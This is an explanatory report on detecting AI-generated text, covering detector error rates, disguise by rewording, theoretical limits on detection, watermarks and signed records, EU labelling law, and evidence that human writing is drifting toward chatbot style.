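Pangram flagged none of the roughly 65 human-written winners from 2012 to 2024 (five a year), so its false positive rate for such fiction is probably below 4.5%. Even at that rate, the chance of three or more false flags among five stories would be less than one in a thousand if the errors were independent. The errors might not be independent if, for example, the 2026 judges happened to favour a style that resembles a chatbot's.

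The Foundation had the better kind of evidence about how the stories were written, but Farook did not describe what the drafts contained, so outsiders can't compare them with the finished stories. The Foundation also had its judges' reputation to protect, just as Pangram had a product to sell. Officially, the matter is settled in the writers' favour. The flags remain unexplained, but they don't prove that any of the writers used AI.

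### The cases that nobody catches

Disputes like these can make generated writing seem easy to spot, because people hear only about the cases that someone noticed. Suppose a reader sees 1,000 texts in a year, of which 200 are generated, and becomes suspicious of 30. If 27 of those suspicions are correct, the reader is right nine times out of ten when suspicious, but has missed 173 generated texts, for a recall of 13.5%. The reader may still feel like an expert, because nobody points out the misses.

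Qureshi had called Nazir's win "a first", but Pangram's scan of the Commonwealth archive also gave the overall winner from 2025 an AI score of 88%. That score doesn't prove the story was generated, and the Foundation's review covered only the 2026 winners. If Pangram is right, though, a generated story won the whole competition a year earlier without a comparable scandal.

The most famous cases aren't necessarily the most widely read. *Shy Girl* had sold about 1,800 print copies in Britain when Hachette withdrew it, according to Newswav's *Horror novel reportedly pulled from publication after suspected use of AI*. Chakrabarty and colleagues' sample contains nearly 2,900 novels above the 25% line, and the 15 highest-earning of these each made at least $220,000 in their first year.

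Researchers can avoid the selection problem only by choosing texts before anyone suspects them, as Chakrabarty and colleagues did when they drew their sample without regard to content. Their count still leaves out any generated text that Pangram misses. Researchers can't estimate how much it misses by testing it on old texts, because those contain no generated text and so can be used to measure false positives but not recall.

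## What changes when someone tries to hide the source?

In an adversarial setting, someone alters the generated work, or the model behind it, so that nobody recognises the source. Students who could fail a course for using a chatbot have a reason to do this, as do people who sell fake hotel reviews or run hundreds of social media accounts that are supposed to belong to real people. People who publish generated romance novels, by contrast, have little to gain from disguising them, and no time to do it if they release one every two days.

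### Motives and costs

Commercial websites have a strong motive to hide that their text is generated, because a page's search ranking affects how many customers a company gets. *SlopShape* (Madler, 2026) describes a market in tools that reword generated text. Someone who sends a generated email has a weaker motive. Recipients think less of a sender who used AI, but they rarely suspect it, so a disguise would gain the sender little.

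Disguising generated text takes time or money, and it can make the text worse. How much that matters depends on the use. In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023), Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues point out that someone hiding the source can accept a bigger loss of quality in a social media post than in a news article.

The makers of detectors also have to keep retraining their programs as generated text changes. The statistician Tewari (2025), in *It’s starting to look like we’ll never come up with a good*, explains that gathering new examples and retraining is costly, so detectors inevitably lag behind the models. A detector has to be available to the public to be useful, but this also helps people who want to evade it.

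Anyone can check work that stays public, such as a novel, again years later with a better detector, so a person hiding its source has to evade detectors that don't exist yet. A student handing in an essay may only have to evade the detector the university uses at the time.

### Is there a limit to detection?

Sadasivan and colleagues proved a limit that applies to every detector. It depends on the total variation distance (TV) between human and generated text:

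TV = ½ × Σ |*m*(*s*) − *h*(*s*)|

Here *m*(*s*) and *h*(*s*) are the probabilities that a machine and a human would write the text *s*, and the sum covers all possible texts. TV is 0 if the two write every text equally often, and 1 if they never write the same text. It is also the largest amount by which any detector's recall can exceed its false positive rate. If TV is 0.1, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 11% of generated ones.

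Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random generated text above a random human one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The AUROC is also the area under a curve that plots recall against the false positive rate as the threshold changes. Recall can never be more than TV above the false positive rate, so the area above the curve is at least that of a triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. This gives

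AUROC ≤ 1 − ½(1 − TV)² = ½ + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.1, no detector can score above 0.595, which is little better than guessing. With a TV of 0.5 the limit is 0.875, and with 0.9 it is 0.995.

The limit hardly matters for undisguised text. In Desai and colleagues' test, GPT-6.1 Sol caught 98.9% of fully generated documents and wrongly flagged 0.1% of human ones. TV can't be smaller than the difference between those rates, so it was at least 0.98 for documents like those. Sadasivan and colleagues were more concerned that someone could train a model to imitate a particular group of writers, which would reduce TV. Chakrabarty and colleagues' models that imitate single novelists may be an example, although Pangram's failure to flag most of the models' passages doesn't prove that TV was small.

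Chakraborty and colleagues reply that the limit is too pessimistic when an investigator can collect several texts from the same source. Detection then depends on the distance between whole collections, which approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of independent texts grows. Any TV above zero therefore allows detection given enough texts, and the number needed grows in proportion to 1/TV².

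Suppose a habit appears in 55% of generated texts and 45% of human ones, and the two groups don't differ in any other way, so the total variation distance (TV) between them is 0.1. A detector that labels texts with the habit as generated and the rest as human is right 55% of the time on an equal mix. If it instead judges a source by whether most of its texts have the habit, it is right about 84% of the time with 101 independent texts and about 98% with 401. If the rates were 52.5% and 47.5%, TV would be half as large, and the detector would need about four times as many texts to reach the same accuracy.

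Chakraborty and colleagues also tested the idea on passages from GPT-2, a 2019 model. A simple program that counted words had an AUROC of 0.73 when given one text and 0.97 when given two from the same source. In another test, they used a program to paraphrase the generated texts first, and detection fell by about 15%, but longer passages were still easier to detect than shorter ones.

Both results are correct, because they concern different amounts of text. The survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that the first result is pessimistic because it ignores how many texts an investigator might have and how long they are. A platform that suspects a bot can examine thousands of posts from one account, while a teacher may have only one essay.

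The second result also rests on assumptions that often fail when someone tries to hide the source. Texts from one source are rarely independent, and Chakraborty and colleagues proved that dependence increases the number needed for detection. More seriously, the proof concerns the best possible detector, which would use the exact probabilities of a human and the machine writing any given text. A real detector has only estimates from examples, and hiding the source changes the machine's probabilities after developers have collected those examples. The proof guarantees that enough text will contain evidence of its source, but developers still have to work out what to look for.

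### Detectors against reworded text

Results are mixed on how well detectors catch disguised text. Jabarian and Imas ran generated passages through a commercial rewriting tool and found that Pangram still missed few of them, but GPTZero and Originality.ai were susceptible to it. They tested only one tool, in 2025, so Pangram may not do as well against others. In the later University of Florida study, commercial detectors failed after a simple change to the model that generated the text.

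Madler tested whether the structure of a text survives when its words change. The human texts were 2,250 blog posts that 268 companies had published before ChatGPT. Five models each wrote a version of every post from a brief based on the original. Another language model then answered questions about every post, such as whether it states its thesis before the first section. A program trained on 176 of these structural features scored a macro-F1 of 97.0% on companies that were not in its training data. Generated posts typically opened with their plan, contrasted a modern approach with an outdated one and closed by restating the thesis.

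Each model then reworded its own posts while keeping the claims, facts and links. This removed an average of 73% of the 13-word sequences in a post, but the score fell only to 96.1%. The program misclassified 18 of the 1,450 reworded posts as human work, compared with 9 before the rewording. *StoryScope*, whose method Madler adapted, also found that editing the style of generated stories made little difference.

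However, a second program that used only 27 features of style lost about as little, falling from 88.1% to 87.1%. The rewording must have left much of the style in place too, so the experiment doesn't show that structure would outlast style under a stronger disguise. Madler did not test commercial rewriting tools, or posts that a person had reorganised. On the original test posts, the structural program wrongly flagged 20 of the 290 human posts, which made up most of its 29 errors. That false positive rate of about 7% is far too high for accusing an author. Madler also runs a company that sells a related product, but has released the code and the questions.

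Disguising a text's structure probably still takes a lot of work. To change which points the text makes, in what order and with what evidence, someone has to decide what it should say, which is a large part of a writer's work.

### Does a warning change how people write?

The threat of detection might affect how people use chatbots. In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) asked 21 people to write short opinion pieces for and against remote work, with a chatbot available. Twelve read in the instructions that an AI detection tool would analyse their submissions. The other nine received no warning. Then 251 judges read pairs of pieces, one from each group, and picked the one they thought was "written by a human". They did not know that every writer had access to the chatbot.

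The judges picked the warned writer's piece in 54.1% of 1,999 comparisons. The two groups' pieces still overlapped heavily on every feature Tabach measured, including sentence length, vocabulary and pronouns. Most writers in both groups had pasted at least one of the chatbot's answers almost word for word. But the warned writers spent longer on each piece, an average of about eleven and a half minutes compared with nine and a half.

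The study is too small to establish an effect. Its 1,999 comparisons reuse 41 pieces by 21 people, so they are far from independent. One warned writer never used the chatbot, and the judges picked that person's two pieces 76% and 72% of the time. Without those pieces, the warned writers' share falls to 52.1%. A share that far from 50% would arise by chance about 7% of the time even if every comparison were independent. Tabach also assigned the writers to groups alternately rather than at random.

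The warning carried no penalty, so a university's warning might have a stronger effect. If the effect is real, it may come partly from people who respond to a warning by writing the piece themselves, which is what a university would want.

### Watermarks, signed records and drafts

A developer can add a mark that doesn't depend on style. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text method. A model could often continue a sentence equally well with either of two words, such as "overcast" or "grey", and the choice is made with a random number. With a watermark, that number is calculated from a secret key and the few preceding words. The choices still look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can check whether the words match the key.

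In a simplified case, a passage has 100 points where two words would do equally well, and the watermarking key selects one of them each time. All 100 match the key in the model's own text, while only about 50 match in text written without the key. If an editor rewrites the model's text at half of those points, about 75 will still match. Fewer than one in a million texts would have at least 75 matches by luck. A short passage might have only ten such points. About one in 18 texts would match at eight or more of them by luck, so eight matches would be weak evidence.

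Someone without the key can match the watermark only by luck, so a plain or unusual style doesn't increase a writer's risk of a false flag, as it can with a detector. Google DeepMind compared users' ratings of watermarked and ordinary Gemini answers and found no significant difference. Whoever holds the key can therefore recognise watermarked text even when readers can't tell it from human work and the model has no house style.

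Code and factual statements carry little of the watermark because they leave few free choices of wording. Light editing probably won't remove it completely, but a complete rewrite will, although Anthropic says the result may no longer count as AI-generated. Claude's key can't be used to detect text from another company's model, and if a developer adds no watermark, there is none to detect. A match shows only that Claude was involved, since people also use it to translate and edit their own writing.

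Most readers can't check text for Claude's mark. According to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*, the company offers the check only to eligible organisations, such as regulators, news media, fact-checkers and educational organisations, and to some business customers.

Anthropic attaches a signed record to files such as pictures, using an industry standard called C2PA. Anyone can read the record with a free tool. Camera manufacturers use the same standard, so a record can also support a photographer's claim that a picture came from a camera. But the record is stored in the file's metadata and can be lost in ordinary handling, so a missing record doesn't prove anything about where a picture came from.

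Investigators can also ask for drafts and editing histories, as the Commonwealth Foundation did. The main drawback is that honest authors need to have kept them. A cheat could invent drafts, but making convincing ones would take much more effort than rewording a finished text.

Some platforms do not try to determine authorship. Madler notes that Google penalises pages produced in bulk to manipulate search rankings, whether people or programs wrote them, and that YouTube looks at signs such as coordinated accounts and the pace of uploads, which better prose does not hide.

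### The EU's labelling duty

Developers are adding marks now largely because European law requires it. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers, who supply AI systems, to mark generated text, images, audio and video in a form that software can read. Deployers, who use the systems, must disclose deepfakes and generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The duty for text doesn't apply if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* covers the duties of both groups.

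Article 50 of the EU AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. A late amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave providers until 2 December to mark the output of systems already on the market, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026). That period has ended, so the marking duty now covers both old and new systems. The Slovenian regulator AKOS adds that the extension never applied to the other transparency duties. Material that entered circulation before August needs no mark, according to the law firm Cobalt, although the Commission recommends adding one where possible. Providers that fail to mark their output risk a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*).

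The practical arrangements lag behind the law. Common technical standards for the marks were still being prepared on the day the extension ended, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (凤凰网, 2026). Poland's enforcement office, the first of its kind in the EU, had begun work only on 28 October. The law also exempts systems that only help with editing and don't substantially change what the user supplied. About 190 organisations had signed the voluntary code of practice by the end of July. Those that follow the code can use it to show that they comply with the law, while others have to convince the authorities that their own methods are adequate.

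The law already affects people outside Europe. Anthropic watermarks Claude's text worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit the mark to one region. By early December, its list of watermarked models included several released before August. Google's SynthID covers text, photos, audio and video, according to the United Nations University.

Readers will see few of these marks. A generated romance novel doesn't inform the public on a matter of public interest, so its publisher can leave it without a visible label. A newspaper can also leave a generated article unlabelled if an editor has reviewed it. IRIS's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* explains that media companies signing the code may rely on their existing editorial procedures for this exception. The marking duty therefore helps an investigator who can read the marks much more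 than it helps someone browsing in a bookshop.

### Casual and adversarial settings compared

Suppose that 20% of a large set of texts are generated, and that a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the human texts. If none of the generated texts are disguised, it catches 98% of them, which is roughly what the best detectors achieve on a model's default style. If all of them are disguised, it catches 30%, an invented figure to represent an effective disguise.

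| | Casual setting | Adversarial setting |
|---|---|---|
| Generated texts caught | 98% | 30% |
| Human texts wrongly flagged | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Share of flagged texts that are generated | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Share of unflagged texts that are generated | 0.5% | 15% |

A flag means almost the same thing in the casual and adversarial settings, because disguising generated texts doesn't make human ones look generated. The lack of a flag is good evidence of a human author in the casual setting, but in the adversarial setting about one unflagged text in seven is generated.

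Readers who aren't suspicious miss most generated text whether or not anyone has disguised it, so a disguise adds little. Practised readers who are looking for generated text may spot disguised text better than a detector that has never seen that disguise, because they can notice several unrelated clues. As a group, Russell and colleagues' experienced readers were hardly ever fooled, even by the disguised articles. However, those articles came from 2024 models, and few organisations can have five such people read everything.

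The setting also determines what a detector is useful for. Researchers who use one to count generated articles on the web will miss the disguised ones, but those are probably a small share where few authors have a reason to hide their use of AI. A university that acts only on a detector's flags will mostly catch students who did not try to hide it. To find the others, it has to ask for drafts or have students explain their work in person.

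## Is human writing moving toward the machine style?

Detectors rely on differences between human and generated text, and those differences can shrink as human writing changes, as well as when models do. People may publish a chatbot's draft or let a chatbot edit their own. They may also pick up its habits from what they read and hear, and write more like it even when they work alone.

### Writing with a model's help

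The best-known experiments on assisted writing used models that are now several generations old. For *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023), 38 experienced writers produced 300 short essays on ten topics. In each session, a writer wrote one essay alone, one with suggestions from the base model GPT-3, and one with suggestions from InstructGPT, a version tuned on human feedback. Each model supplied about a third of the text in the essays it assisted. The essays written with InstructGPT were about 8% more alike than the solo essays, on a score that compares the wording of their main points. Those written with GPT-3 were not significantly more alike, which fits the evidence that post-training narrows what a model produces.

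The software recorded every keystroke, so Padmakumar and He could separate the text people typed from the InstructGPT suggestions they accepted. The text people typed themselves was as varied as before. The essays became more alike because of what InstructGPT added, and the writers showed no sign of imitating it. Each essay took only about 15 minutes, though, so the experiment could hardly have detected a gradual change in how people write.

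Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some writers story ideas from a language model. Readers found these stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained the most. But the stories were more alike than stories people wrote alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer does better by taking the ideas but readers get a narrower range of stories.

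Newer experiments don't repeat these exactly, but they suggest the same conclusion. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), one contributor planned each story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Judges rated stories made entirely by AI as more creative than those made entirely by humans, but the AI stories differed less from one another.

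The researchers then gave people a single role in each chain and left the rest to models. When people planned the stories, variety rose and creativity ratings stayed at the AI level, although models did all the later work. When people revised the stories, variety also rose, but the ratings fell. People tended to cut or transform parts of a story, while models kept and elaborated on the existing text. Each condition had only 21 to 24 complete chains, so the ranking of the roles is less certain than the contrast between people and models. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports a similar pattern for metaphors, where variety was lost mostly when a model supplied the ideas.

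People who edit with a language model can lose their own wording even if they keep their ideas. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* measured how much a revision changes an essay's mix of words, on a scale where 0 means no change. People revising their own essays scored between 0.2 and 0.3. GPT-5 mini's revisions scored nearly three times as high, and many were above 0.7. If thousands of people use the same model as an editor, their texts will move toward the words it uses most.

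### Four decades of scientific prose

Scientific papers are a good place to look for such changes because archives hold dated copies of them in large numbers. Hubarava and Ineichen (2026), in *Accelerated Drift of Scientific Prose in the LLM Era*, analysed the abstracts of 638,937 preprints on AI, statistics, quantitative biology and medicine, posted up to April 2026. For each feature of style, they fitted the monthly average with

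*y* = β₀ + β₁*t* + β₂*I* + β₃*T*

where *t* is the month, *I* switches from 0 to 1 when ChatGPT was released in November 2022, and *T* counts the months since then. β₂ measures any sudden jump and β₃ any change in slope. A word that had been rising steadily for years and kept rising at the same rate would have a β₃ of zero, so the method doesn't mistake a steady trend for a new one.

In all four fields, words grew longer faster than before, and the maximum depth of nested phrases in a sentence began to fall. On a standard readability formula, abstracts of AI papers gained an extra 0.54 school grades of difficulty per year over the earlier trend, or nearly two grades by April 2026. Medical abstracts gained 0.17 a year. Hubarava and Ineichen don't attribute the changes to chatbots, because translation software, editorial practice or fashion could also have contributed. But when they tested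 other dates on a sample of features, the trend changed most at November 2022 in 19 of 20 comparisons.

The timing looks less clear over a longer period. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues, 2026) analysed the full text of 14,262 papers from 44 years of CHI, the main conference on human–computer interaction. The 2024 conference was the first for which authors could have used ChatGPT, because they submitted their papers in September 2023. The table gives the typical paper's figures, with rates per 10,000 words.

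| Measure | 2020 | 2023 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average word length, in letters | 5.3 | 5.4 | 5.8 |
| Reading ease (lower is harder) | 32.3 | 28.3 | 18.6 |
| Nominalisations | 513 | 552 | 663 |
| First-person words | 169 | 176 | 142 |
| Passives | 112 | 108 | 95 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 93.6 | 91.8 | 128.9 |

Reading ease fell by 4.0 points in the three years before authors could have used ChatGPT and by 9.7 in the three years after. Kosch and colleagues conclude that chatbots sped up a change that was already under way. They estimate that the shift to longer words began in 2021 or 2022. CHI replaced its page limits with a word limit in 2021, and authors who no longer had to save space may have begun to write differently. Word length rose by about the same amount in short and long papers, so longer papers can't explain the change. But Kosch and colleagues can't separate the effect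 of the new rule from other causes that began at the same time.

Most of the changes since 2023 make human writing more like machine prose, which has more nominalisations and fewer pronouns. The word "of" also became much rarer, as phrases like "adaptation of the user interface" were replaced by noun stacks like "user interface adaptation". Clark and colleagues found the same kind of noun stack in the writing of recent models. The fall in passives is weaker evidence, because it began in the 1980s.

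Kosch and colleagues argue that CHI papers did not become homogenized, partly because their vocabulary grew more varied. However, this measures variety within each paper, and papers with rich vocabularies can still resemble one another. The Economist found that chatbots use more rare words than journalists do, so a wider vocabulary may be a sign of their influence. The share of four-word phrases that appear in more than one paper is a more direct test of similarity. From 2021 to 2025 it rose from about 0.39% to between 0.42% and 0.45%, then returned to 0.39% in 2026. The rise was small and began before ChatGPT was released.

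*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also plays down the change. It found that the use of slightly over a thousand words had shifted, out of tens of millions of distinct words in its collection of papers. But most distinct words in any large collection are names, symbols and rare words, so a thousand fairly common words could make up a noticeable part of what people read. The words that declined include "good" and "happen".

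These counts can't show whether a scientist typed a word or accepted it from a chatbot. Counts of students' words have the same limit. *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing* found that 39 of 97 verbs became significantly more common in reports written after chatbots appeared, and that "enhance" went from 14 uses to 122. A word can also become more common because writers' topics change. In the real papers that *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* analysed, "prompt" became nine times as frequent, probably because more researchers now write about prompting.

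### Do people talk like chatbots?

To find out whether people's own habits have changed, researchers need language that a chatbot can't have supplied. Keystroke-logging experiments provide some, and unscripted speech provides much more. Conference talks are less useful because speakers often prepare a script. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words such as "significant" were becoming more common in machine-learning talks, but a chatbot could have helped to write those talks.

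*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025) compared conversational science and technology podcasts from before and after 2022, using 22.1 million words from an equal number of episodes in each period. Twenty words that chatbots overuse became about 23% more common on average, while 87 synonyms hardly changed. Use of "surpass" more than doubled, but "crucial" and "realm" declined. Use of "align" rose by 37%, though people on technology podcasts were also talking more about aligning AI.

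Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since extended their 2024 study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, to 824,634 podcast episodes, with data up to April 2026. They used a program to exclude episodes that sounded scripted. They estimated how common each word would have been without ChatGPT by combining other words that chatbots neither favour nor avoid and whose use had followed the same trend before its release. In science and technology podcasts, "delve" appeared in 44% more episodes than expected between 13 and 18 months after the release. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common.

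In the podcasts Anderson and colleagues studied, use of the rare word "delve" rose 44%, from 2.9 to 4.3 uses per million words. At 150 words a minute, that is one extra use in about 80 hours of talk, so a listener would find the rise hard to notice.

Yakura and colleagues also tested the cause directly in an experiment with 496 people. Participants played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" rather than "cup", chosen at random for each person. After three minutes of unrelated tasks, they described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 had noticed anything odd about its vocabulary. This is strong evidence that people pick up a chatbot's words, although it can't show how long they keep them.

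*Accommodation Goes Both Ways* (Blevins, 2026) found that users in real ChatGPT conversations, across eight languages, adapted to its style about as much as they would to another person's. But hundreds of millions of people talk to the same few models, which pulls them toward a single style. ChatGPT adapted to its users far more than they did to it, which may slightly weaken that pull.

Some of the words people pick up from language models may come from the raters who help train those models. *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts* (Juzek, Ming and Hernandez, 2026) compares text from six model families with medical abstracts and identifies overused words, such as "additionally" and "strategy", without a hand-made list. It also estimates how much of each shift in word use came from preference tuning. If raters' tastes shape a model's vocabulary and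 users then adopt it, a small group's preferences could spread to people who are unaware of that influence.

### Avoiding the machine style

People also have a reason to avoid the machine style, because they may be accused of using AI. *Who will speak for the em dash?* (Crick, 2026) reports that the name "ChatGPT hyphen" for the em dash caught on in March 2025, after someone used it to complain about a fashion brand's advertising and a podcast repeated it. *Why is AI obsessed with the em dash?* (Drucker, 2026) reports that in May 2026 social media users accused Nike of using AI because of a dash in a post about the tennis player Jannik Sinner. The sentence with the dash also began "This isn't just history", so it had two of the best-known marks of AI writing. *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* (Hale, 2026) reports that professional content creators now worry about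 sounding like AI.

Worry doesn't show that people have changed how they write, and the fall of "delve" has more than one possible explanation. In CHI papers, "delve" went from 0.07 uses per 10,000 words in 2022 to 0.64 in 2024 and back to 0.06 in 2026. Over the same years, "underscore" rose from 0.12 to 0.83 and then to 1.23. Kosch and colleagues think that authors trying to avoid suspicion would have dropped more of the suspect words, so they attribute the fall to newer models that no longer produce "delve". Authors may not know that "underscore" is suspect, but changes in the models probably explain much of the fall.

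Yakura and colleagues found that by early 2026 the use of "delve" in speech was 15% below the expected level in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a general sample. If people had only stopped meeting the word in chatbots' answers, their use of it should have drifted back to its old level. The 35% figure is uncertain, with a margin from 7% to 57%, but it suggests that some speakers now avoid the word. Other words, such as "boast" and "meticulous", have stayed above their expected levels, perhaps because fewer people associate them with AI.

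Dashes have not become rarer overall, even if some writers now avoid them. Kosch and colleagues counted every kind of dash between words, because the different kinds are often confused in scanned papers, and found a rise from 1.2 per 1,000 words in 2025 to 2.1 in 2026, the highest rate in 44 years. One conference is weak evidence, but dash counts in newsletters and web pages have risen too. Some authors may be giving up dashes while chatbots add more to other people's text.

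Avoidance can also backfire when the models change. In Druck's count, GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes far less often than people did before ChatGPT, so a writer who gives up dashes to look human now writes a little more like Astra. Chatbots help non-native speakers write formal English, but Yakura and colleagues warn that readers may come to treat the vocabulary they learn this way as a sign of low skill.

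### When the human examples are partly generated

Developers train and test detectors on collections of human text. In September 2026, TechRadar's *AI may be changing the meaning of human writing* reported that computational linguist Fırat Mıhcı had studied how generated text could enter those collections. One model writes a draft, a second rewrites it to remove the usual signs of machine writing, and an editor approves it. The text is then published under a person's name, and a developer who collects published writing will label it human.

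Mıhcı counted AI-associated words in 18,989 abstracts from 2019 to 2026. After late 2022, their rate rose from 1.9 to 14.0 per 10,000 words in computational linguistics and from 1.7 to 8.7 in neuroscience, but only from 0.9 to 1.3 in mathematics. The counts show that this vocabulary has entered the scientific record, but not how many abstracts a model had rewritten or whether any detector had learned from them. Mıhcı founded the company HumanizeMy.ai and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

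The risk follows from arithmetic, however, whatever its present size. Take again the word that appears in 1% of human articles, 5% of generated ones and 2% of a new collection, a quarter of which is therefore generated. If a fifth of the supposedly human reference articles are in fact generated, the word appears in 1.8% of them, and the estimate becomes

(2 − 1.8) / (5 − 1.8) ≈ 6%

The researcher would miss three quarters of the generated articles.

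Even slight contamination can spoil a test of a detector. Suppose a detector has a recall of 95% and a true false positive rate of 0.1%. If 2% of the test texts labelled human are actually generated, the detector will correctly flag nearly all of them, and its false positive rate will appear to be about 2%, twenty times too high. A developer who raises the threshold to correct this will make the detector worse. Hard-negative mining, which adds wrongly flagged human texts to the training data, is especially vulnerable because it would select the mislabelled texts and train the detector to accept them as human.

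Developers can avoid contamination by using only texts from before ChatGPT, as researchers already do to check false positives. But if people's writing has changed since then, a detector built on those older texts may become more likely to flag it as machine-written. If a scientist learned to write "user interface adaptation" from recent papers, their writing would look slightly more machine-like than a 2019 author's, even if they had never used a language model.

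Recent text that is certainly human is hard to collect. Doshi and Hauser had to discard stories by people in their human-only group who admitted using AI, and Schaeffer and colleagues abandoned their pilot collection of human answers for a similar reason. Researchers could watch people write or record their keystrokes, but this costs far more than downloading web pages and wouldn't produce the variety of letters, reports and novels that a detector has to classify.
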